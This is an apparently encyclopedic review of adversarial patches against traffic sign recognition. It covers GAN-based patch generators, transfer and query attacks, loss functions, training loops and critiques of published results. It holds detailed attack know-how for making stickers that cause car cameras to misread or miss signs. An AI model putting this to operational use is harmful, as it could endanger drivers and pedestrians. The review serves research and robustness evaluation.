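# GAN-generated adversarial patches and black-box attacks on traffic sign recognition

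## Traffic sign recognition, adversarial patches and what an attacker knows

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the camera function in a car that detects road signs and identifies their type. Nearly all current TSR systems rely on deep neural networks, and a network that reads ordinary images well can still give a wrong output when an image contains a pattern computed to cause an error. An adversarial patch is a visible, localized pattern of this kind, such as a printed sticker. Researchers have also produced such patches with generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators whose output can look like an ordinary picture or scrawl instead of noise. The software in a production car is closed, so an important question is whether a patch made on one model also works on another that the attacker has never accessed.

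### From the camera to the dashboard

A camera behind the windscreen sends frames to a detector network, which returns a bounding box, a class and a confidence score for each sign it finds. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, distinguish fast one-stage detectors, such as YOLO, from two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, which propose candidate regions before classifying them and tend to be more accurate. They found direct evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 use windscreen cameras for traffic sign recognition. Many commercial systems also use spatial memorization, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position.

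Some systems use one network to locate signs and another to classify them. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild* that this is because signs in the same category share a shape and general appearance, which helps in locating them, but differ in the details that distinguish one sign from another.

The result goes to the driver or to the speed controller. In the European Union, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the rules for intelligent speed assistance. The system determines a "perceived speed limit" from road signs, infrastructure signals, map data or a combination of these. It must show the driver that limit, and it must either warn the driver when the car exceeds it or try to keep the car at or below it. For numerical signs, it must determine the limit no later than two seconds after the car passes the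 sign. The system is mandatory in new vehicles from 7 July 2024, according to Electronic Design's *Mobileye Launches First Camera-Only ISA System to Meet New EU Standards* (2023). Mobileye, which supplies chips for this purpose, says its product reads both explicit speed signs and indirect cues such as the type of road.

Few other sources of information can correct a misread sign. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) notes that lidar and similar sensors cannot compensate for this camera error, because only the camera captures what is printed on a sign. A map can store the legal speed limit for a road, but a recital of the EU regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) gives a real numerical sign precedence over any other information in the vehicle. The recitals also mention the possibility of vandalised and manipulated signs,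 but the binding recognition requirement applies at least to signs without significant damage, so a system can pass type approval without being tested on a sign with a sticker.

### Cropped signs and whole scenes

Most published attacks have had an easier target than this pipeline. Pavlitska and colleagues found in 2023 that most attacks were still aimed at classifiers, which here means models that receive an image already cropped to one sign. These classifiers are usually trained and tested on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012) compiled it from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in 2010. It holds 51,840 images in 43 classes, taken from more than 1,700 physical signs, with 30 images of each sign from the sequence the camera recorded as the car passed.

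According to the benchmark's own page, *GTSRB dataset*, each image is a tight crop of one sign with a border of about 10%, and sizes range from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels. The sign is usually near the middle, but the crop is off-centre if the sign was close to the edge of the camera frame.

In the 2011 GTSRB competition, a committee of convolutional networks classified 99.46% of the cropped test images correctly, compared with 99.22% for the best human participant and 98.84% for the average one. Zhu and colleagues warned that such results did not mean the problem was solved. A GTSRB classifier never has to find the sign or process an image without one. In a road scene, by their estimate, a typical sign might measure 80 × 80 pixels in a 2000 × 2000 frame, about 0.2% of the area, among many objects that resemble signs. On their benchmark of Chinese street scenes, the general-purpose detector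 Fast R-CNN had a recall (the share of real signs found) of 24% for signs up to 32 pixels across and 86% for the largest group. Their purpose-built network reached 87% and 88% for the same two groups.

Other datasets also cover whole scenes. *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* has 900 road images with zero to six signs each, and *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) has 100,000 street-level images from around the world and more than 300 sign classes.

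The difference is large for a patch. A sticker that covers a tenth of a sign's face takes up nearly a tenth of the classifier's input in a tight crop. In the 2000 × 2000 frame, the same sticker occupies 640 of four million pixels, and when the sign is far off and only 32 pixels wide, the whole pattern is reduced to roughly 100 pixels. A high success rate on GTSRB crops is therefore weak evidence that a patch would fool a detector in a moving car.

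### The patch as arithmetic

Placing a patch on an image comes down to one formula, applied to each pixel separately:

x' = (1 - m) * x + m * d

Here x is the original image, d is the patch and m is the mask, a grid that holds 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. Where m is 0 the original pixel survives, and where m is 1 the patch pixel replaces it. In a grid of nine grey pixels (0 for black, 255 for white) with a patch two pixels wide:

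```
    x (image)       m (mask)      d (patch)       x' (result)
  90   90   90      0  0  0      0    0    0     90   90   90
  90  200  200      0  1  1      0   10  250     90   10  250
  90  200  200      0  0  0      0    0    0     90  200  200
```

For the centre pixel the sum is (1 - 1) * 200 + 1 * 10 = 10. For the top-left pixel it is (1 - 0) * 90 + 0 * 0 = 90.

The centre pixel has moved by 190 grey levels. Most earlier attacks could change every pixel, but each by no more than a small amount ε. With ε = 8, the centre pixel would have to stay between 192 and 208. A patch is limited in area but not in strength, so people can see it, although they may take it for dirt or graffiti. The formula also gives a fair control, called the occlusion baseline. Setting both patch pixels to a flat 128 covers the same part of the sign without any pattern. Only the success a patch achieves beyond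 this baseline is due to its pattern.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the attack in this general form. They wanted a single patch that would push any scene towards a chosen class wherever it lay in the picture. They wrote A(p, x, l, t) for the operation that transforms patch p by t (a rotation or a change of scale) and pastes it into image x at location l, and then looked for

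p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the target class and the average E runs over many images, locations and transformations. The search uses gradients. For each pixel of the patch, the network's own derivatives give the direction of change that raises the probability of ŷ, and the attacker repeats small steps in that direction. Because the average includes many backgrounds and positions, the result cannot depend on any one of them.

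Brown and colleagues' experiment already included the main comparison of the later literature. They trained one patch on five image classifiers together and tested it on the same five, and they trained another on four and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they used a photograph of a toaster, the target class. In each trial they pasted the patch at a random place in a random test image, using 400 images for each patch size, and counted a success when the classifier's output was "toaster". Both kinds of patch did far better than the photograph. In their view, this happens because a classifier must assign one label to each image, and the patch is more salient to it than any real object.

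"Adversarial Patch" also reports a test with a printed sticker. A classifier that had been used to train the patch identified a photographed object as a "banana" with 97% confidence, then reported "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker was placed on the table. The attack transferred only partly to a third-party phone application, and only when the patch filled a significant part of the image. The paper suggests this may be because the colours had not been optimized for printing.

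Other researchers developed local patterns at about the same time. One group had fooled face recognition with patterned glasses in 2016, and in 2017 another put robust stickers on stop signs (the RP2 attack). *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, also lists LaVAN, a concurrent attack that was limited to digital images, and the later PatchAttack, which used reinforcement learning to make patches without access to the model's internals. In 2018 the stop-sign work moved from classifiers to detectors. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Liu and colleagues introduced PS-GAN a year later, using a GAN to produce stickers that look like scrawls.

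A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a latent vector, a list of numbers usually drawn at random, into an image. The discriminator receives both real and generated images and scores how likely each is to be real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate the two kinds better and adjusting the generator so that its images score higher. After many rounds, the generated images resemble the real ones, and the generator can then produce a new image from each new latent vector without the discriminator. "Adversarial" refers to this contest between the networks, not to attacks. To obtain a patch, an attacker adds the aim of making a sign recognition model fail, either while training the generator or later by searching for a suitable latent vector.

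### What the attack is meant to achieve

In a misclassification attack, the system detects a real sign but assigns it the wrong class, such as reading a 100 km/h limit as 40. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the system should report, and non-targeted if any wrong class will do, which is easier. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real sign at all. An appearing attack makes the system report a sign that is not there.

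A patch can only cause misclassification in a GTSRB classifier. The classifier gives every crop one of 43 labels, none of which is "no sign", so results on crops cannot show that a patch hides a sign. An attack that hides signs has to target a detector and use a different objective, which is to lower the detector's confidence in the box around the sign.

An appearing attack does not require touching a sign, and Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, mention billboards, the rear of a vehicle and clothing as carriers. Their method uses a text-to-image diffusion model instead of a GAN, and they report an average success rate of 83.3% in physical tests over varied distances, angles, lighting and sign types. An attack should count as successful only if people do not also read the pattern as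 a traffic sign, because otherwise it is just a fake sign. In their user study, 68% of participants recognized the images from an earlier diffusion-based attack as traffic signs, and Ma and colleagues disqualify such images for that reason.

Researchers disagree about which goal is more serious. Wang, Xie and colleagues focus on hiding signs because it disables the function the customer bought. Ma and colleagues consider appearing attacks more severe because they are harder to discover and easier to repeat, and give the example of a system "seeing" a 5 km/h limit on a motorway. The European rules partly support the second view for speed limits. A system with map data may still have the right limit if the camera misses a real sign, but a system built in the spirit of the recital will prefer a false sign reported by the camera to the map. The rules do not cover stop signs, where the case for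 treating hiding as more serious is stronger.

### How much the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model's architecture and parameters. This setting is the most efficient because the attacker can compute exact gradients, as Brown and colleagues did. It suits a laboratory that wants to know how badly a model can fail.

In a semi-white-box attack, the attacker needs the target model only to train a generator. Once trained, the generator produces patches without further access to the model, which also saves computation. The method does not help an attacker who never had access to the model.

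Black-box attacks work without access to the model's internals. One approach is to query the model by submitting images and using the outputs to improve the patch. Some query attacks try random changes and keep those that help, while others estimate the gradient from differences between the outputs. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues attacked a GTSRB classifier when they could see only its predicted labels. They trained a substitute network on those labels and attacked the substitute, and the attack also worked on the original classifier. Pavlitska and colleagues describe this as the first black-box attack in this field.

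In the other method, transfer, the attacker makes the patch on a surrogate, which may be any similar model available, and applies it to the target without having queried it. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving systems, uses a strict definition that rules out queries and access to the target's parameters but lets the attacker optimize on surrogates. Many texts use a looser definition. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) both class query and transfer attacks as black-box. A "black-box success rate" can therefore come from an attacker who received thousands of outputs from the target or none at all.

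Transfer attacks are the natural choice against a commercial car. Wang, Xie and colleagues note that commercial TSR systems are closed-source and that no effective general method exists to reverse-engineer them, which rules out white-box and semi-white-box attacks. Query attacks are possible in principle but slow, because the attacker would have to print each new version of a physical patch and drive past it. Each attempt also reveals little, since the car shows its driver only a symbol, without confidence scores. Showing the patterns to the camera on a television screen, as one group did in 2019, is faster, but the car still displays only a symbol.

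A transfer attack needs only public material. The road-scene datasets are available for research, detectors such as YOLO are open, and the group behind the stop-sign stickers released its models and code. Ma and colleagues follow the usual order of designing the attack as white-box, measuring it on other open models and finally trying it on commercial systems. They also note that patches optimized pixel by pixel tend to overfit the surrogate and then fail on other models. Testing on the surrogate won't reveal this failure, because the patch works there. The attacker needs access to a car with the target system to find out, and one who revises the patch after each drive is making queries again.

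## Training a generator to produce patches

Brown and colleagues' search starts again for every new patch, and every step runs through the attacked model. Other researchers soon tried training a second neural network to output the adversarial pattern directly. Most of the computation goes into training this network, which can then produce a pattern in a single pass.

### Networks that output adversarial images

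Two early systems of this kind did not make patches. They changed every pixel of an image by a small amount, but later patch generators took over most of their parts. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, built AdvGAN from a generator G, a discriminator D and the classifier f under attack. G receives an image x and returns a perturbation G(x) of the same size. The sum x + G(x) then goes both to D, which scores how closely it resembles an unaltered image, and to f. Training looks for the generator that minimizes

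L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge

where α and β are weights. L_adv falls as f becomes more confident in the class the attacker has chosen, and L_GAN is the usual contest with the discriminator. L_hinge, which equals E[max(0, ||G(x)|| - c)], stays at zero while the perturbation is smaller than a bound c and grows once it is larger.

Xiao and colleagues reported that their trained generator produced 1,000 adversarial images in less than 0.01 seconds, while an optimization method took more than three hours. In a test on handwritten digits, they also found that the discriminator, which is meant to improve the images' appearance, made the attack stronger. With the same limit on the perturbation, the classifier f assigned the attacker's class to 98.3% of the images under the full objective and to 91.1% without the discriminator's loss term, L_GAN.

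Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, found the opposite, that adding a discriminator gave "sub-optimal results", although they give no figures for that comparison. They trained their generator only on the loss for fooling the classifier. It turns either a fixed random pattern into one perturbation for any image, or a given image into a perturbation made for it. Without a discriminator, a single perturbation changed the output of the VGG-16 classifier on 93.9% of 50,000 photographs, and the image-specific version took 0.28 milliseconds per image. Later patch generators have one discriminator, several or none.

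Xiao and colleagues also attacked classifiers whose internals they treated as hidden. They trained a copy on the hidden classifier's outputs, then trained the generator against the copy. When they built the copy once, from ordinary images, 10.3% and 13.3% of attacks succeeded against two classifiers of small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset). When they kept submitting newly generated adversarial images to the hidden classifier and updating the copy with the outputs, success rose to 78.5% and 81.8%. Both versions are query attacks, and the stronger one needs new queries throughout the generator's training.

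### The parts of PS-GAN

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, applied the idea to patches and to traffic signs. They observed that signs in many old cities already carry scrawls and stickers, so a patch that looks like a scrawl should not seem out of place. Their system, PS-GAN, therefore starts with a drawing, called the seed patch. The seeds for traffic signs come from QuickDraw, a public collection of 50 million sketches in 345 categories. They used 20 of these categories, including backpacks, baskets and aircraft carriers, and 20 classes of GTSRB signs. They scaled each sign image to 128 × 128 pixels and each seed to 16 × 16, about 1.5% of the image area.

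The generator is a U-Net. Its encoder reduces the seed drawing step by step to a compact description, and its decoder expands that description into an image of the original size. Skip connections carry fine detail directly from encoder layers to the matching decoder layers, which helps the output keep the lines of the drawing. PS-GAN has no latent vector in the usual sense. Its only randomness comes from dropout, which switches off some of the network's units at random, and a different patch requires a different drawing.

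Liu and colleagues describe the seed and the attacked image as joint inputs, but in their formulas and training algorithm the generator receives only the seed. The algorithm then pastes every patch in a batch onto every image in the batch. The image therefore affects where the patch goes but not how it looks, so the patch can harmonize with the signs only on average.

The discriminator receives a whole sign image, either clean or with a patch pasted on, and estimates how likely the image is to be real. Because the real examples are clean signs rather than signs with genuine graffiti, training against the discriminator pushes the generator towards patches that change the sign as little as possible. A separate loss term keeps the patch looking like a drawing.

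The attacked model F is a classifier with fixed weights. In the main GTSRB experiment, F is a publicly available sign classifier that Liu and colleagues call VY.

### Choosing the position with Grad-CAM

PS-GAN does not search for a position by trial and error. It uses Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping (Grad-CAM), a technique developed to show which parts of an image a classifier's decision depends on. Inside a convolutional network, each layer produces a set of feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly some visual pattern is present at each place. Grad-CAM computes how much the score y_c for class c would change with each cell of feature map A_k, and averages this over the map's cells to get one weight:

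α_k = average over i, j of ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

The attention map is then the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and -0.2. A cell where their values are 2 and 1 gets 0.5 * 2 - 0.2 * 1 = 0.8. A cell where their values are 0 and 3 gets -0.6, which is set to 0. The patch goes where the resulting map has high values.

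Liu and colleagues computed these maps on a VGG16 network that they had retrained on GTSRB, so their choice of position assumes that VGG16's attention is a fair guide to VY's. To check that attention maps identify good positions, they trained the attack at 64 fixed positions and recorded how far the patch had to depart from its seed to reach a 50% success rate. The positions that needed the least distortion matched the high areas of the attention map, but Liu and colleagues judged this by comparing two pictures and did not measure the agreement.

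### The objective and one round of training

Let s be the seed patch, G(s) the generated patch and x' the sign image x with G(s) pasted on at the position that Grad-CAM indicates. Training then solves

min over G, max over D of L_GAN + λ L_patch + γ L_adv

with these three terms:

```
L_GAN   = E[ log D(s, x) ] + E[ log(1 - D(s, x')) ]
L_patch = E[ || G(s) - s || ]
L_adv   = E[ log P_F(x') ]
```

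L_GAN is high when the discriminator scores clean signs near 1 and patched signs near 0. The discriminator is trained to raise it and the generator to lower it, which makes patched signs more like clean ones. L_patch is the distance between the generated patch and the seed, so minimizing it keeps the patch close to the original sketch. L_adv is the logarithm of the probability that F assigns to the correct class. It falls from about -0.1 to about -3.0 as that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.05, so minimizing it makes F less likely to choose the correct class. The attack is non-targeted because L_adv doesn't favor any particular wrong class.

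The loss terms often push a single pixel toward different values. For example, where a blank part of the sketch lies over the red rim of a sign, L_patch pushes the pixel toward the sketch's blank colour, L_GAN pushes it toward red, and L_adv pushes it toward whatever value most reduces F's confidence, which may be neither. The weights λ and γ control the balance between the terms. Liu and colleagues set γ to 1.0 and λ between 0.002 and 0.005.

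Each training round has two stages. In the first, the program draws a batch of sign images and a batch of seeds, generates a patch from each seed, computes an attention map for each image and pastes every patch onto every image. A batch of 64 images and 64 seeds gives 4,096 patched signs. The program then keeps the generator fixed and adjusts the discriminator to distinguish the patched signs from the clean ones. It repeats this stage a set number of times. In the second stage, it draws fresh batches, keeps the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator once to lower the combined objective. F supplies gradients throughout but never changes. Liu and colleagues trained for 250 epochs, or passes through the data.

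### Appearance against strength

Papers on these attacks often report the classifier's accuracy under attack, which can mislead readers because a lower number means a stronger attack. Xiao and colleagues write that AdvGAN came first in a public contest "with 92.76% accuracy". This is the accuracy the defended classifier kept, so the attack fooled it on about 7% of the images. The PS-GAN results are also accuracies under attack.

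| Image given to the classifier | GTSRB | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| Unaltered seed patch | 85.6% | 67.6% |
| PS-GAN, strong appearance constraint | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| PS-GAN, weak appearance constraint | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Brown and colleagues' method | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| LaVAN | 3.1% | 4.7% |

The unaltered seed serves as an occlusion baseline because it covers the same area with an ordinary drawing. On cropped traffic signs, it lowers the classifier's accuracy by only 3.9 percentage points, and the optimized version lowers it by another 73.1, so almost all of the effect comes from the pattern. The pattern's contribution is less clear on ImageNet photographs, where the drawing alone lowers accuracy by 20 points.

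The PS-GAN rows also show that the attack weakens when the patch has to look natural. Under the strong constraint, it is weaker than both earlier methods, which put no limit on how the patch looks. PS-GAN outperforms those methods on GTSRB only when Liu and colleagues loosen the constraint, and they say that large distortion strengthens the attack "at the cost of obvious visual fidelity loss". Two intermediate settings left accuracies of 10.9% and 7.8%.

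The ranking among the three unconstrained attacks should be given little weight. Every accuracy under attack in the table is within a tenth of a percentage point of a multiple of 1/64, and the batch size is 64. If each figure comes from a single batch, the gap between 1.5% and 4.7% is only two images. The drop from 85.6% to 12.5% is far too large for such a small sample to explain.

People usually notice the constrained, scrawl-like patches when they are looking for them. *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020), which proposes a rival method, reports a test in which people marked the images where they detected a synthetic patch. Across 102 answer sheets, they marked 89.90% of the images with PS-GAN patches, 93.63% of those with Brown and colleagues' patches, 36.96% of those with the rival method's patches, and 12.15% of the untouched images. *Generating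 Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) also describes PS-GAN's output as less realistic than real scrawls. The 2020 test is somewhat unfair to PS-GAN, because a person who is looking for patches will notice a scrawl that a driver would dismiss as vandalism.

### What the generator saves, and why it is semi-white-box

On GTSRB, PS-GAN took 0.106 seconds to produce a patch, compared with 61.2 seconds for Brown and colleagues' method and 65.4 seconds for LaVAN. PS-GAN's time excludes its 250 epochs of training, which the other two methods do not need.

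L_adv is the part of the training that depends on the target model, F. To adjust the generator, the attacker has to calculate how each pixel of the patch affects F's output, which means backpropagating through every layer of F. After training, the attacker needs only the generator to turn a new sketch into a patch, and only their own VGG16 attention network to choose its position. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "semi-whitebox" for attacks that need this access to the target model only during training, and Liu and colleagues adopted it.

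A generator's speed is a limited advantage in physical attacks, because a patch made with Brown and colleagues' method also works on many images without further access to the model. Someone who wants one sticker saves about a minute with PS-GAN but first needs a long training run. A generator is more useful for making many different patches, for instance to train a more robust classifier, as Xiao and colleagues suggest for AdvGAN. To attack a production car, the generator has to be trained on a surrogate model, and the attack then depends on whether the patches transfer to the car's model. Liu and colleagues tested their patches on other classifiers and, in printed form, on a real sign, and classification accuracy fell sharply in both tests.

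### Designs with more discriminators, or none

Later work has revised the least stable part of PS-GAN, the competition between its generator and discriminator. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) describes one variant, MultiD-WGAN, which uses several discriminators to make patches both more aggressive and more authentic.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, keep the U-Net but drop the discriminator in TSEP-Attack, their patch generator for traffic signs. They argue that GAN training converges slowly and that the generator receives conflicting gradients when it has to satisfy a discriminator and fool a classifier at once. In their view, this conflict is worse when the patch's position and shape are fixed, as with their patch along the sign's edge, because training then has fewer ways to meet both demands.

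Explicit measurements of appearance replace the discriminator:

L_total = L_adv + λ1 L_color + g(ΔE) λ2 L_texture

ΔE is the difference between the average colour of the patch and that of its surroundings, on a scale designed to match human perception. The function g is close to 0 when this difference is large and approaches 1 as the colours converge, so texture counts only when the colours nearly match. Unlike PS-GAN's generator, this one also receives the sign image and a sample of its texture, so it can adapt the pattern to each sign. Ji and colleagues report a success rate of up to 90%, where success means a classifier gives a sign image the wrong class.

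These measurements are easier to optimize than a discriminator, but they only cover properties chosen in advance. A discriminator can in principle detect any regular difference between real and patched signs. The two designs also differ in patch shape, position and training data, so comparing their published scores does not establish which approach makes better patches.

### A black-box claim examined

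In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a conditional GAN that produces realistic patches for a class the attacker chooses. They claim success rates above 99% on general image classifiers "under strict black-box constraints". If that were right, a generator would no longer need the target model even in training.

Their training algorithm is short. For each image, a surrogate ResNet-50 produces a Grad-CAM map for the chosen class, and the patch goes to the map's highest point. A U-Net converts the seed into a patch, the program pastes the patch onto the image, and it computes

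L = -log P(target | x') + λ1 || G(s) - s || + λ2 || φ(G(s)) - φ(s) ||

φ stands for the internal activations of a fixed VGG16 network, so the last term keeps the patch similar to the seed in content as well as in individual pixels. The program then updates the generator's weights θ using the gradient of L. The algorithm has no discriminator, despite the "GAN" in the paper's subtitle.

The question of access turns on P. Kazoom and colleagues identify it as the probability that the victim, their word for the target model, assigns to the chosen class. By the chain rule, the gradient of this first term is a product:

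∂L_adv/∂θ = (∂L_adv/∂x') · (∂x'/∂G) · (∂G/∂θ)

The last two factors concern the pasting step and the generator, both of which the attacker controls. The first factor measures how the victim's output changes with each input pixel, and computing it requires the victim's architecture and weights. Kazoom and colleagues stress that the victim models are "frozen", which means that training does not alter their weights, not that the weights are hidden from the attacker.

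As described, the method is semi-white-box, like PS-GAN, and only the choice of position does not use the victim model. The black-box label would fit better if the attacker estimated the first factor from many queries, but the paper describes no estimator and reports no number of queries. It would also fit better if P came from the surrogate, which would make this a transfer attack, but the paper reports no results for patches trained on one model and tested on another. The paper's comparison of methods uses the label just as loosely when it lists PS-GAN as a black-box, targeted attack. The paper also states that the method generalizes across architectures, which seems to mean that the procedure works when repeated against each victim. That is a much weaker claim than that one patch works on all of them.

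The 99% figure also comes from ImageNet photographs rather than traffic signs. It applies to 64 × 64 patches on 224 × 224 images, where the patch covers about 8% of the image and Grad-CAM selects its position. On GTSRB, with three vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of square tiles), the success rate was between 95.0% and 98.5% for 64 × 64 patches and between 89.5% and 97.1% for 32 × 32 patches. The share of images assigned the chosen class was lower in every case, with a minimum of 80.1%. Kazoom and colleagues define the success rate in one place as the share of images assigned the chosen class and in the appendix as the share assigned any wrong class. Only the appendix's definition fits these GTSRB results.

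Their evidence on Grad-CAM placement is mixed too. Against one transformer on GTSRB, 32 × 32 patches succeeded on 89.5% of images at the Grad-CAM position, 41.5% at the centre and 1.3% at random positions. Against another, central placement worked almost as well as Grad-CAM placement (95.1% and 97.1%). The paper's results for one ImageNet model conflict. The main results give 79.9% for central and 87.9% for random placement, while a later test with the same clean accuracy and the same Grad-CAM score gives 99.9% and 97.9%. Position probably matters, but these results don't establish how much.

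### The same approach against detectors

All the generators described so far attacked classifiers. A detector is harder to fool with a patch because it makes many predictions per image, and the patch may have to affect objects it does not cover. In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) adapted PS-GAN-style joint training to attack the YOLOv3 detector. They used photographs of everyday scenes and trained the generator to make pictures of flowers.

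The number and timing of generator updates affected both the patches' appearance and their effect on the detector. Updating the generator once per step, together with the discriminator, produced distorted patches that had no effect on the detection of nearby objects. Adding a second generator update, based on the detector's loss, produced recognizable flowers that lowered the detector's confidence. Moving the single update to the end of the step suppressed more objects, but the patch no longer looked like a flower. Ji and colleagues later gave this conflict between appearance and attack strength as their reason for abandoning the discriminator.

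Pavlitskaya and colleagues also trained patches meant to work on any image and compared them with a plain black square on 45 test images. They measured average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. Averaged over all classes, it fell from 43.8% to 4.2% with the black square and to 3.9% with the jointly trained patch, so the overall score barely distinguishes the effect of the patch's pattern from the effect of covering part of the image. The differences were larger for detecting people, where average precision fell from 80.3% to 55.2% with the square, to 46.0% with the naturalistic GAN patch and to 28.4% with a conventional, conspicuous patch. Beyond the drop caused by the square, the GAN patch reduced average precision by about a third as much as the conventional patch.

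For traffic signs, the closest counterpart is a student paper from the Bandung Institute of Technology, *Generating Naturalistic Adversarial Patch Using Generative AI for Robustness Evaluation* by Sya'ban, Rinaldi and Rahardjo. The institute hosts it on its website, and it lists no journal or conference, so its results call for more caution than those of a reviewed study, though its design is careful in some respects. Sya'ban and colleagues replaced the classifier in PS-GAN's objective with YOLOv8x, fine-tuned on 18 classes of Indonesian signs. They defined L_adv as the detector's highest confidence in the correct class among the boxes that overlap the real sign. Before pasting a patch, their program fits it to the sign's outline and adjusts its brightness and contrast to the scene.

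They report an "attack success rate" of 8.02% on YOLOv8x and 9.85% on YOLO12x, a detector they did not use in training. Both figures are relative drops in mAP50-95, which is average precision taken over all classes and over increasingly strict requirements for how well a predicted box must fit the sign. For YOLOv8x, the score fell from 0.885 to 0.814, and 0.071 / 0.885 = 8.02%. This does not mean that the patch fooled the detector on 8 signs out of 100, and the figure is not comparable to PS-GAN's results on crops.

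Since Sya'ban and colleagues also tested the unaltered sketches, it is possible to split each drop into a part due to the sketch and a part due to the optimized pattern:

| Detector | Clean | Seed patch | Adversarial patch | Total drop | Drop beyond the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x (used in training) | 0.885 | 0.860 | 0.814 | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.880 | 0.856 | 0.820 | 6.8% | 4.1% |
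| YOLOv8n | 0.861 | 0.807 | 0.757 | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| YOLO11x | 0.877 | 0.856 | 0.839 | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| YOLO12x | 0.873 | 0.834 | 0.787 | 9.9% | 5.4% |

The pattern adds about the same amount to the figures for YOLOv8x and YOLO12x, so it seems to transfer, but its effect is small. The paper presents the higher figure for YOLO12x as a sign of strong transferability, but most of the difference comes from the plain sketch, which disturbs YOLO12x more.

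YOLOv8x's recall, the share of signs it found, was 98.6% on clean images, 93.6% with plain sketches and 88.9% with adversarial patches. The test set had 176 images, and all of the patches were digital.

Achieving even this modest effect made the patches look less natural. In a survey of 24 people, the adversarial patches received an average naturalness score of 32.6%, compared with 43.1% for the sketches they came from. Participants ranked the most effective patches as the least natural.

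## Searching a pretrained generator for a patch

The generators described so far learned to draw patches and to attack a model in the same training run, and the two aims conflicted. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) separated these aims in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* by taking a GAN that could already produce realistic pictures, keeping its weights fixed and searching for a latent vector whose image made a detector fail. They wanted to hide people from surveillance cameras with a printed T-shirt, so their results concern pedestrians, not traffic signs.

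### One round of the search

Hu and colleagues mostly used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet photographs. Its latent vector z has 120 entries, while the 128 × 128 colour image it produces has 49,152 pixel values. A second input sets the class of object in the image. They fixed it at "dog", so every candidate patch starts out as a picture of a dog.

The program draws the first z at random from a standard normal distribution. It then repeats these steps:

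1. The generator turns z into a patch, P = G(z).
2. The program pastes P onto the clothing of each person in a batch of eight photographs.
3. The detector processes the patched photographs and returns boxes with scores.
4. The program computes a loss from the patch and the highest scores, and then the gradient of that loss with respect to z.
5. It moves z a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

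The loss has two terms, weighted by λ:

```
L_total = L_det + λ L_tv
L_det   = (1/N) Σ_k max over b of [ D_obj(k, b) * D_cls(k, b) ]
L_tv    = Σ_i,j sqrt( (P(i+1, j) - P(i, j))² + (P(i, j+1) - P(i, j))² )
```

In L_det, k indexes the N photographs in the batch and b indexes the boxes in each photograph. D_obj is the detector's estimate that a box contains any object, and D_cls is its estimate that the object is a person. If two boxes in a photograph have D_obj × D_cls products of 0.72 and 0.30, only the 0.72 counts toward the loss. Once the search lowers that box's product below 0.30, it targets the other box.

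L_tv is the total variation of the patch, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. A pixel with value 0.5 whose lower and right-hand neighbours have values 0.8 and 0.9 contributes sqrt(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Total variation is zero for a patch of one colour and high for random noise, so this term favours smooth images. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

The gradient of the detection loss passes back through the detector, the pasting step and the generator, as in PS-GAN's training, but it ends at z instead of at the generator's weights. Both networks stay as they are and only z moves:

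z ← κ(z - η ∇L_total)

η is the step size, and κ keeps z within set limits. Hu and colleagues print a plus sign in front of the gradient, which taken literally would raise the loss they say they minimize. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, who apply the method to a stop sign, write the update with a minus sign. One patch took up to 1,000 passes through 614 training photographs, or about 77,000 updates.

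### Limits on the latent vector

During training, the generator received only vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, whose entries are mostly near zero. Its output may not resemble a photograph when entries of z are far from zero. The function κ therefore clips every entry of z to between -τ and τ. If τ = 2 and an update moves an entry to 2.3, κ sets it back to 2.

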